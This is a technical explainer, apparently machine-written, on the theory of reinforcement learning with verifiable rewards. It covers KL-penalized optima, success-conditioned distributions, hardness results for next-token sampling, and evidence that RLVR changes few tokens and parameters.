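# How one shared policy network approximates many success-conditioned distributions

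## The ideal for a single prompt: the base model conditioned on success

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program can check the answer. The model writes several answers to a question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like those that passed more probable. The name dates from Tülu 3, a published recipe for the training that follows pretraining, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). RLVR has since become standard for improving models at mathematics and programming.

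In theory, the ideal result of this kind of training on a single question is a model that gives only the correct answers it gave before, in the same relative proportions. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so it usually cannot reach this ideal on all of them at once and ends up somewhere nearby. We need to define the ideal exactly to say where the model ends up and how close that is.

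### Policies, verifiers and KL divergence

A prompt $x$ is the text a model receives, and a response $y$ is the complete text it writes back, including its reasoning. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, $\pi(y\mid x)$, which researchers call a policy. The base model, $a(y\mid x)$, is the policy before training with the checker. Language models give every token a probability above zero, so $a$ gives every possible response a probability above zero too.

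The checker, or verifier, is a function $r(x,y)$ that equals 1 if it accepts response $y$ to prompt $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the usual kinds: matching a final answer against a reference solution, running code against tests, and checking a constraint such as the output format. The verifier can be wrong; for example, an incomplete test suite will pass some broken programs. The ideal below is defined by acceptance rather than correctness, so it inherits the verifier's errors. A policy's pass rate $\mu$ on a prompt is the probability that the verifier accepts its response, and $A$ denotes the base model's pass rate.

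The last ingredient is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

with natural logarithms here. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise, and the order of the arguments matters. If $P$ splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two responses and $Q$ splits it evenly, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is about 0.37 and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ about 0.51. When $P$ is a policy and $Q$ is a target it should match, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\|\text{target})$ is the reverse KL, and it punishes the policy for putting mass where the target has little. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\|\text{policy})$, punishes it for missing what the target covers.

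### Reward alone leaves a tie

The obvious objective is the expected reward, which for a 0/1 reward is the pass rate. Many policies can reach the maximum pass rate of 1, so this objective doesn't determine a single ideal policy.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example of a prompt with five possible responses. The base model gives them probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25) and the verifier accepts the first three, so the base model succeeds with probability $A=0.5$. A policy that always gives the first response scores 1, and so does one that picks evenly among the first three, or any other mixture of them. The objective therefore doesn't favor a policy that keeps the base model's variety over one that always gives the same accepted response.

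Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) raise a stronger objection in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, arguing that maximizing reward makes a language model collapse onto its highest-scoring text. This is true for a graded reward with a single best response. For a 0/1 reward, collapse is one of infinitely many optima, and whether training reaches it depends on the optimizer.

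### The penalized objective and its optimum

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the base model. For one prompt (dropping $x$ from the notation), the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,a),\qquad \beta>0,$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence. To find the best policy, define the tilted distribution

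$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\sum_y a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and measure how far an arbitrary policy is from it. Since $\log p_\beta(y)=\log a(y)+r(y)/\beta-\log Z_\beta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,a)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\log Z_\beta .$$

The first two terms on the right are $-J_\beta(\pi)/\beta$. Rearranging gives

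$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the reverse KL to $p_\beta$, which is zero only at $\pi=p_\beta$. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calls this result "known" and credits it to the Gibbs variational principle, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the same proof justifies variational inference in statistics.

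Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and later papers cite them for this interpretation. For a 0/1 reward, subtracting 1 from the reward changes nothing after normalization, so the likelihood is 1 for an accepted response and $e^{-1/\beta}$ for a rejected one. This is equivalent to a noisy test that accepted responses always pass and rejected responses pass with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$. The tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on passing this test. When $\beta$ is large, the test is unreliable and the update is modest; when $\beta$ is tiny, passing the test is almost conclusive evidence of success. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also draws this contrast between strong and weak penalties. Korbak and colleagues trace the idea to control as inference, an older framework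 that treats choosing good actions as a statistical inference problem.

### What the tilt does when the reward is 0 or 1

With only two reward values, the sum in $Z_\beta$ shrinks to two terms, $Z_\beta=1-A+A\,e^{1/\beta}$. The tilt multiplies every accepted response by the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the rejected ones alone, and rescales the total to 1. Two accepted responses therefore keep exactly the relative odds they had under the base model, and so do two rejected ones. Only the split between the groups moves:

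$$\mu_\beta=\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-A+A\,e^{1/\beta}},\qquad \log\frac{\mu_\beta}{1-\mu_\beta}=\log\frac{A}{1-A}+\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

The second form comes from *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This form shows that the penalty always leaves some failures, because adding a finite number to the log-odds never brings the pass rate to 1.

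In the toy example, take $\beta=1/\log 9\approx 0.455$, which makes the factor 9. Then $Z_\beta=0.5+0.5\times 9=5$. The first response goes from 0.10 to $0.10\times 9/5=0.18$, the second from 0.22 to 0.396 and the third from 0.18 to 0.324, while each rejected response drops from 0.25 to 0.05. The pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second response is still 2.2 times as probable as the first.

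Why the odds inside each group stay put is easiest to see by splitting the penalty. Write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for a policy restricted to accepted and to rejected responses, each renormalized. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,a)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\mu)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(A)\big)+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\,a^+)+(1-\mu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\|\,a^-),$$

where $\mathrm{Bern}(\mu)$ is a coin that lands on "accepted" with probability $\mu$. (The plasticity paper writes this out for the forward KL; the algebra is the same in this direction.) The reward depends on $\mu$ alone. Rearranging probability inside either group costs divergence and earns nothing, so the optimum leaves both groups as they were.

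The same $\beta$ has very different effects on easy and hard prompts. At $\beta = 0.455$, a prompt with a base pass rate of 0.1 ends at 0.5, and one that starts at 0.9 ends near 0.99. Dymetman notes that reaching a pass rate of 0.9 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 when starting from 0.1, and about 0.45 when starting from 0.5. He recommends thinking in terms of the target pass rate and treating $\beta$ only as a setting to adjust to reach it. That seems sensible for one prompt, but a training run normally uses one $\beta$ for thousands of prompts.

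Real algorithms do not always optimize $J_\beta$ exactly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common one in RLVR, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. Mroueh derived the best policy for each round of GRPO without its clipping of large updates. This policy still multiplies the probabilities of all accepted responses by one factor and those of all rejected responses by another. The factors depend on the current pass rate, so the process can settle at a different pass rate from the one above, but the relative odds of responses within each group stay the same.

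### Letting the penalty shrink

As $\beta$ tends to 0, the probability of an accepted response, $a(y)/\big(A+(1-A)e^{-1/\beta}\big)$, tends to $a(y)/A$, and that of a rejected response tends to 0. The limit is the success-conditioned distribution

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{a(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{A(x)},$$

the base model restricted to accepted responses and renormalized. In the example it is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). Some papers call it the filtered model, and Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, make it the explicit target of training. Given enough patience, anyone can sample from it without training at all: draw from the base model, throw away what the verifier rejects, and keep the first response that passes. That takes $1/A$ draws on average, which is two in the toy example and a million for a prompt the base model solves once in a million tries.

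The tilted distribution converges to $p^*$ in a fairly strong sense as $\beta \to 0$. Dymetman shows that the forward KL from $p^*$ to the tilted distribution is $\log\big(1+\tfrac{1-A}{A}e^{-1/\beta}\big)$, which equals $-\log\mu_\beta$ and goes to zero. The reverse KL, however, is infinite for every positive $\beta$ because the tilted distribution still puts some mass on rejected responses.

Of all the policies that always pass, $p^*$ is also the closest to the base model. Let $q$ be any distribution supported on accepted responses. On those responses $a(y)=A\,p^*(y)$, so

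$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{A\,p^*(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)-\log A .$$

The second term is the same for every such $q$, and the first is zero only at $q=p^*$. The smallest KL divergence from the base model that allows passing every time is therefore exactly $-\log A$, regardless of how many responses are accepted or what they contain. This minimum is 0.69 in the example and 13.8 for the one-in-a-million prompt.

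The table puts the candidates for the toy prompt side by side, at $\beta\approx 0.455$.

| Policy | Probabilities of the five responses | Pass rate | KL to base model | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Tilted | 0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.732 |
| Success-conditioned | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.685 |
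| Even over accepted | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.745 | 0.661 |
| Always the first | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.303 | −0.048 |

Reward alone cannot tell the last three rows apart. The penalty can, and it ranks the memorized answer below the untrained model.

The advantage of $p^*$ over another policy $q$ that always passes is $J_\beta(p^*)-J_\beta(q)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, which is positive for every positive $\beta$ but shrinks in proportion to $\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$ the success-conditioned distribution beats "always the first" by only 0.016, and at $\beta=0$ the two tie. Some groups do train with $\beta=0$, as Kruszewski and colleagues note. The limit result doesn't guarantee that they end at $p^*$, because it describes the optimum as $\beta$ approaches zero, whereas at $\beta=0$ every policy that always passes is optimal.

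Training can approach $p^*$ without a tiny $\beta$ by moving the anchor. Suppose training reaches the tilted optimum, adopts it as the new reference, and starts again. Each round multiplies the odds of acceptance by another $e^{1/\beta}$. Zhang (2026) derives in *Beyond the Last Loop* that $m$ such refreshes give the same policy as a single round with $\beta/(m+1)$. In the toy example, one refresh raises the pass rate from 0.9 to about 0.99.

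All of this requires a base pass rate above zero. A language model's pass rate is positive in principle wherever an acceptable response exists, but it can be too small to matter. At $\beta\approx 0.455$, for example, a pass rate of one in a million rises only to nine in a million. Mroueh saw something similar when training a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The average pass rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%, but pass rates that started at zero hardly changed. This is weak evidence because he tracked only a few problems, all from outside the training set, and estimated each pass rate from 50 samples.

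### The freedom the result assumes

The derivation lets $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ be any distribution. Mroueh says explicitly that switching from optimizing weights to optimizing over distributions assumes the model class is large enough to represent every policy. Zhang gives each complete response its own logit, an adjustable score that nothing else shares. Under that assumption, setting the ideal distribution for one prompt doesn't change the distribution for any other.

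The identity $J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta)$ holds for any policy, including one that a network can express. Only the final step, the claim that some available policy brings the divergence to zero, depends on this freedom. Korbak and colleagues warned that a parametric model might be unable to represent the posterior, and they treated choosing a target and approximating it as separate problems, either of which can fail on its own. Li and colleagues observe that in practice training takes gradient steps on parameters that all the prompts share, often with little or no KL penalty.

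## Why one finite network cannot match every prompt's ideal

A network can miss the success-conditioned distribution for two reasons. First, computing the ideal probability of the next token can take too long, even for a single prompt. Second, the same weights serve every prompt, and there may be fewer weights than probabilities to set. Both arguments are sound, but their conclusions are weaker than they first appear, and experiments suggest that most of the gains from training with a verifier come from very small changes.

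### The next-token rule

The definition of $p^*$ gives probabilities for complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. To translate between the two, keep the prompt fixed and let $s$ be a prefix, meaning the tokens written so far. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the base model, continuing from $s$, ends up with an accepted response. Before the first token, $V$ is just the pass rate $A$. Under $p^*$, the probability that a response starts with $s$ is

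$$p^*(s)=\frac1A\sum_{y\text{ starts with }s}a(y)\,r(y)=\frac{a(s)\,V(s)}{A}.$$

Dividing the value for $s$ followed by a token $v$ by the value for $s$ alone gives

$$p^*(v\mid s)=a(v\mid s)\,\frac{V(sv)}{V(s)}.$$

So the ideal multiplies each token's base probability by the chance of eventual success after the token, divided by the chance before it.

Suppose a base model starts its response with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5, and succeeds with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Its overall probability of success is $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.9=0.5$, so conditioning on success gives A a probability of $0.5\times0.1/0.5=0.1$ and B a probability of $0.5\times0.9/0.5=0.9$. Accepted responses can start with either token, and the ideal favors B only because the base model's continuations succeed more often after it.

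A sampler can pass every time without matching $p^*$. For example, it could pick the first token 50–50, as the base model would, and steer away from failures only afterwards. Its KL divergence from the base model would then be 1.20, against 0.69 for $p^*$. A network trained with a KL penalty still has to anticipate how likely each token is to lead to success. The tilted distribution follows the same rule with $V(s)$ replaced by $1-V(s)+V(s)e^{1/\beta}$, and at the earlier setting of $e^{1/\beta}=9$ the two tokens get probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82.

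In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) measured how far a sampler without foresight is from the ideal distribution $p^*$. They wanted 30-token texts containing the word "amazing" from Gemma-2B, which produces them by itself 0.23% of the time. A simple sampler let the model write freely and forced "amazing" in as the last token if it hadn't appeared yet. The forward KL from $p^*$ to this sampler was 6.06. The KL to Gemma-2B itself is $-\log 0.0023$, or about 6.07, so by this measure the sampler was no closer to the ideal than the original model, even though it always met the constraint. Training a network toward $p^*$ and filtering out its remaining failures reduced the KL to 0.63.

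### Why the chance of success can be hard to compute

$V(s)$ is hard to compute because it sums over every way the text could continue. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". This requires adding up the probabilities of all such texts, and their number grows exponentially with the length. If the constraint only fixes how the response opens, the model can avoid the sum by starting from that opening and continuing as usual. If the base model looks only at the last few tokens, as older n-gram models do, a program can merge all prefixes that end the same way and compute the sums for simple constraints efficiently. This merging doesn't work for a neural language model, because its predictions can depend on the entire prefix.

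Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that, under a standard assumption from complexity theory, no shortcut exists in some cases. Their proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true/false values to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Checking a proposed assignment is fast, but nobody knows a method for finding one that is fast on all formulas. Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked fast. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some of these problems have no fast solution method, where "fast" means in time polynomial in the length of the input.

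Lin and colleagues consider strings made of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, and give each string a weight that shrinks by a factor of three per symbol. This is a success-conditioned distribution whose base model picks 0, 1 or "stop" with equal probability at each step, and whose verifier accepts a formula with a correct solution. Both are easy to run. If we add a new variable $z$ to any formula and write "or not $z$" into every clause, the new formula always has solutions with $z=0$, and it has one with $z=1$ exactly when the original formula is satisfiable. If the answer lists $z$ first, the ideal probability that its first token is 1 is therefore above zero exactly when the original formula is satisfiable, so a network that could compute this probability for every formula would solve satisfiability.

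The theorem allows the weights to hold any precomputed information, however much computation it took to produce, as long as the number of weights grows only polynomially with the length of the text. It therefore needs an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and no amount of data or training compute can overcome this limit. A lookup table could, but its size grows exponentially. Lin and colleagues also use a related construction to show that even approximating the nonzero next-token probabilities to within a constant factor is infeasible.

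Kim and colleagues adapted the argument to filtered models, assuming only P ≠ NP. They proved that for some polynomial-time language model and polynomial-time verifier, no polynomial-time language model has exactly the distribution $p^*$. The base model writes a formula and a candidate assignment, and the verifier checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula. If a network matched $p^*$, anyone could feed it a formula as a prefix and multiply its next-token probabilities, and the product would be positive only for satisfiable formulas.

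Ordinary networks also miss $p^*$ because they never give a token zero probability, so some probability always stays on rejected responses. The theorem shows that even a network that could output zeros couldn't match $p^*$ for every prompt.

In these proofs, the verifier contains the hard problem. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, put it in the base model instead and used a verifier that only checks length. Their model writes a random assignment to the variables of a formula, stops if the assignment is a solution, and otherwise writes a filler token before stopping. The probability of stopping at the shorter length is then the fraction of assignments that are solutions. Computing it exactly means counting the solutions, which is believed to be even harder than finding one. This base model is artificial, built around a formula, so the result describes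 the worst case, not typical text. Pachet and Roy accept that language models often come close to satisfying such constraints.

Training doesn't need exact probabilities, only a network that samples from nearly the right distribution. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, show that some distributions remain out of reach even when a small error in forward KL is allowed. A program can easily write a number followed by its prime factors if it chooses the primes first and multiplies them, but a model that has to write the number first must then factor it, which seems infeasible for large numbers. Similarly, if $f$ is a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute but hard to invert, pairs of $f(x)$ followed by $x$ are hard to generate from left to right. These pairs are also a success-conditioned distribution, for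 a base model that writes random bits and a verifier that checks whether the first part equals $f$ of the second. Better training cannot remove this limit, because the result covers every efficient next-token procedure, including one designed with full knowledge of the target.

How much this matters for RLVR depends on the pass rate $A$. The earlier method of drawing from the base model until a response passes also works one token at a time. Before each token, it draws continuations until one passes and keeps only that continuation's first token. This still samples exactly from $p^*$ and takes on average at most $1/A$ draws per token, or at most ten at a pass rate of 0.1. Sampling from $p^*$ is therefore infeasible only where the base model almost never succeeds, as in the one-way-function example, where the probability that random bits pass shrinks exponentially.

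In the satisfiability example, the modified formula has a pass rate of at least one half when the base model guesses the assignment at random, so sampling is easy. Matching the ideal probability of $z=1$ is hard, but that probability can be tiny. With 40 original variables and a single solution, it is about one in a trillion, and a network that missed it by a factor of a thousand would behave the same in practice.

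A real network does a fixed amount of computation per token and must have learned to predict $V$ from the prefix, rather than running ten trial continuations inside each step. None of the hardness theorems establishes how well a network can predict $V$ on ordinary mathematics problems.

The closest thing to a positive result is Cao and Vempala's *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025). It proves that minimizing next-token loss, for a recurrent network of suitable size, produces a model whose output no small checker can reliably distinguish from the training data by looking at $k$ tokens at a time. A small enough verifier is such a checker, so a model trained this way on accepted responses would pass almost as often as those responses do. The required network size grows polynomially with $k$, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially, so the theorem is consistent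 with the factoring example, which Cao and Vempala discuss. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum.

### What written-out reasoning changes

In RLVR, models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and every extra token gives the network another round of computation. Lin and colleagues prove that autoregressive models are more powerful when they can write hidden text before the visible text. For example, a model can write a hidden assignment and then a visible formula that the assignment satisfies. This ensures that every visible formula is satisfiable, which the model could not guarantee by writing the formula directly. Hidden text after the visible text does not make the model more powerful. Arnon and colleagues find a similar advantage for models that can insert tokens anywhere. Such a model can write the prime factors first and then insert their product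 in front.

This trick doesn't work when responding to a prompt, because the formula or number comes first and the model has to work forwards from it. A polynomial number of reasoning tokens, each taking polynomial time, still takes polynomial time in total, so if factoring is hard, reasoning of that length can't reliably factor large numbers. But reasoning lets a model search. If one attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 and the model can recognize a success, a response with ten independent attempts succeeds about 65% of the time.

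The next-token rule still applies to the reasoning, so matching $p^*$ means giving every reasoning token the right probability. Matching only the distribution of final answers is a weaker requirement, since many distributions over reasoning lead to the same distribution over answers.

### Counting weights

So far the obstacle has been the amount of computation, but sharing weights would be an obstacle even with unlimited computation. Suppose there are $N$ prompts with $K$ possible responses each. The probabilities for one prompt add up to 1, so specifying them takes $K-1$ numbers, and specifying $N$ unrelated targets takes $N(K-1)$. As the $d$ weights of a network vary, the tables of probabilities it can produce for all the prompts form a set of at most $d$ dimensions. If $d$ is smaller than $N(K-1)$, this set has zero volume in the space of all tables, just as a curve has zero area, so a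 table chosen at random will almost certainly lie outside it.

The inequality holds easily for language models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model used in many RLVR experiments, has about 7.6 billion weights. Even if each token had only two options, a single prompt would have 8.6 billion possible 33-token responses, more than the number of weights.

However, the count rules out only an exact match, and only for almost all tables. A set with zero volume can still come arbitrarily close to every point, as a line does when it winds around the surface of a doughnut at an irrational slope. To bound the distance, we have to consider finite precision. With $b$ bits per weight, the network can represent at most $2^{bd}$ different policies. Covering all tables to within an error of $\varepsilon$ per number takes roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{N(K-1)}$ policies, so if $bd$ is less than about $N(K-1)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$,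 the network cannot match some tables even to within $\varepsilon$ per number.

The targets in RLVR are not random, though. Consider a network with a single weight $\theta$ and two prompts with two responses each. Suppose the ideal probability of the first response is 0.1 on one prompt and 0.9 on the other. If the network gives the first response the probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ on both prompts, it can't match both targets. If its design flips the sign of $\theta$ on the second prompt, then $\theta\approx-2.2$ matches both. Both designs have one weight for two free numbers, but only the second can represent how the targets vary between prompts.

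Real targets have a lot of structure of this kind. The base model's weights and the verifier's code determine $p^*$ for every prompt, so the whole collection of targets has a description not much longer than the base model. Counting weights therefore can't show that a network of about the same size is unable to express them. The obstacle is again the amount of computation needed to evaluate $V$.

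Sharing weights across prompts can affect what a network learns even when the network has more weights than its targets have free numbers. A later section describes an example, a small transformer trained on 64 prompts. Even so, a large network may well fit all its training prompts.

### How little training changes

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR, along responses that the trained models wrote. The distribution stayed nearly the same at more than 98% of token positions with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe, and at more than 83% with DAPO, a less constrained method without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, changed many more positions. If every prompt needed its own unrelated adjustment, RLVR should have had to change the model much more.

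They then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and used the SimpleRL model's tokens only where the two models disagreed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, the SimpleRL model's level. Replacing about 5% of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's lowered its accuracy to about 8%.

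This is roughly what the next-token rule predicts. Most tokens barely affect the chance of success, so $V(sv)/V(s)$ is close to 1 and the ideal barely changes their probabilities. Along an accepted response, these ratios multiply to $1/A$. At a pass rate of $A = 0.08$, an accepted response becomes 12.5 times as likely, and a few tokens can account for that increase. Sparse changes are therefore compatible with $p^*$, but a policy that drops half of the base model's correct solutions could also produce them.

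Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found similar numbers in four pairs of base and trained models. The trained model's most probable token differed from the base model's at 1–4% of positions, and it was nearly always among the base model's top five. Swapping in the trained model's token at every disagreement reproduced its accuracy exactly, as it must, because they always took the most probable token and the swaps therefore reproduce the trained model's own text. A more informative test swapped tokens wherever the base model was uncertain, without checking for disagreement. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair and recovered much of the gain in the others. Updating on only 10% of tokens during training can also produce substantial gains, according to *Beyond Entropy* (2026).

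The evidence on weights is harder to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 72% of the weights of one model, PRIME, never changed during training. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices and were close to full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test of whether a stored weight had changed and found that fewer weights stayed unchanged in recent models, such as 36% after one long training run. That is still far more than the 2.8% that *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports for a supervised run on a model of similar size.

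Rounding is part of the explanation. Models commonly store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that a single update must exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. RLVR uses small learning rates for stability, so most updates fall below this threshold even though nearly every weight has a nonzero gradient. A count of unchanged weights partly reflects step size and number format, so it is a poor guide to how many weights the task needs.

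Limiting the number of trainable weights in advance is a better test. The usual method, LoRA, freezes the network and adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to some of its weight matrices. Akgül and colleagues trained adapters with under 0.5% as many weights as the base model to imitate RLVR-trained models on 100 problems. With these adapters, the base model matched the RLVR-trained models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

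Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer parameters. They built the correction to each weight matrix from that matrix's main directions, mixed these through fixed random matrices, and trained only the mixing coefficients, which layers can share. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, up from 76%.

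The headline figure needs some care. In another of their evaluations the same untrained model already scores 88% on GSM8K, which leaves much less to gain. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Their results after training on harder problems, averaged over six benchmarks, are more useful:

| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
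| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not listed |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| About 100,000 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

An adapter with 196 parameters recovers 87% of the gain from full training on the first model but only 29% on the second, where even 100,000 parameters leave a visible gap. The adapter size needed evidently depends on what the base model can already do.

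Thirteen numbers cannot hold a separate correction for each of thousands of training problems, so they must change something that many prompts have in common, such as a tendency to work more carefully or to finish in the right format. This is good evidence that the targets overlap heavily, and it weakens the case that sharing a network must worsen the fit. But these experiments measure accuracy, and a policy can become more accurate while getting the relative odds among correct responses wrong. They show that a small shared change can raise pass rates a lot, but not that it brings the policy close to $p^*$ on every prompt.

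### Misspecification gap and optimization gap

When a trained network ends up at some distance from its target, there are two possible explanations: the network can't express anything closer, or it can and training didn't find it. Let $D(\theta)$ be the total mismatch between the policy with weights $\theta$ and the targets, for some chosen divergence and some weighting of the prompts. If training ends at $\hat\theta$, then

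$$D(\hat\theta)=\underbrace{\inf_\theta D(\theta)}_{\text{misspecification gap}}+\underbrace{D(\hat\theta)-\inf_\theta D(\theta)}_{\text{optimization gap}}.$$

The misspecification gap is what remains at the best possible weights, and the optimization gap is whatever training adds to it. Dymetman calls a policy family misspecified when it doesn't contain $p^*$, and regards this as the normal situation in practice. He illustrates it with a toy experiment on a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before. Both gaps depend on the choice of divergence $D$, which has to be finite. The reverse KL to $p^*$ isn't, so one would use the forward KL or aim for the tilted distribution.

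The hardness theorems and the dimension count concern only the misspecification gap. Lin and colleagues state that they ask whether good weights exist, not how to find them. But experiments measure the sum. The network that Kim and colleagues trained ended 0.63 from its target even after filtering, and we cannot tell from this number alone whether a better setting of the same weights existed.

Comparing training methods on one network can partly separate the misspecification gap from the optimization gap. If RLVR ends at a distance of 0.6 and another method brings the same network to 0.2, the misspecification gap is at most 0.2 and RLVR's optimization gap is at least 0.4. If the other method also fails to get below 0.6, the network might still be able to get closer, because a third method might succeed. Morris and colleagues provide a rough example, using accuracy instead of a divergence.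 With the same 13 trainable numbers, reinforcement learning reached 91% on GSM8K and supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. The same policies were available to both methods, so the adapter's size can't explain why supervised fine-tuning scored lower. It ended at different weights because it was trained to imitate given solutions instead of maximizing reward.

RLVR also seems to explore only part of what a network could express. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR updates to a given base model fall in much the same regions of the weight matrices across datasets and algorithms, and largely avoid the directions that matter most in the original weights. They attribute this to small, KL-limited steps and to the geometry of the pretrained network. If a better fit required moving along the avoided directions, RLVR would be unlikely to find it, even if the network could express it.

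## Training on many prompts as a single weighted projection

A training run draws its prompts from a dataset, and one network with weights $\theta$ has to respond to all of them. Let $d(x)$ be the probability of drawing prompt $x$. Training maximizes the average of the single-prompt objectives, weighted by $d(x)$. Averaging the earlier single-prompt identity in the same way shows exactly what the shared network optimizes.

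### The average over prompts

For one prompt, the penalized objective equals $\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p_\beta)$. The average over prompts is therefore

$$J(\theta)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\big[\log Z_\beta(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\beta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the score of a policy that matches the tilted distribution on every prompt, and it doesn't depend on $\theta$. A network's score is lower by exactly $\beta$ times its average reverse KL. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also derives this result. Dymetman points out, for a single prompt, that this holds within any set of policies, so the best weights are the ones that minimize the network's average reverse KL.

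This is one projection rather than a separate one for each prompt. The average above is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of a random prompt and the policy's response, $d(x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the distribution $d(x)\,p_\beta(y\mid x)$, because the factor $d(x)$ cancels inside the logarithm. Each prompt is weighted by how often it comes up.

If the network could match every target, the prompt weights wouldn't affect the optimum, because any positive weighting of the mismatches reaches its minimum of zero at the same policy. When the targets conflict, the weights determine which prompts the network fits worse.

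### Fine-tuning on accepted responses

A simpler way to train is to sample responses from the base model, discard those the verifier rejects, and train the network to imitate the rest. The loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim a(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Since $a(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=A(x)\,p^*(y\mid x)$, we can rewrite the inner average as an average over the success-conditioned distribution:

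$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\Big[A(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

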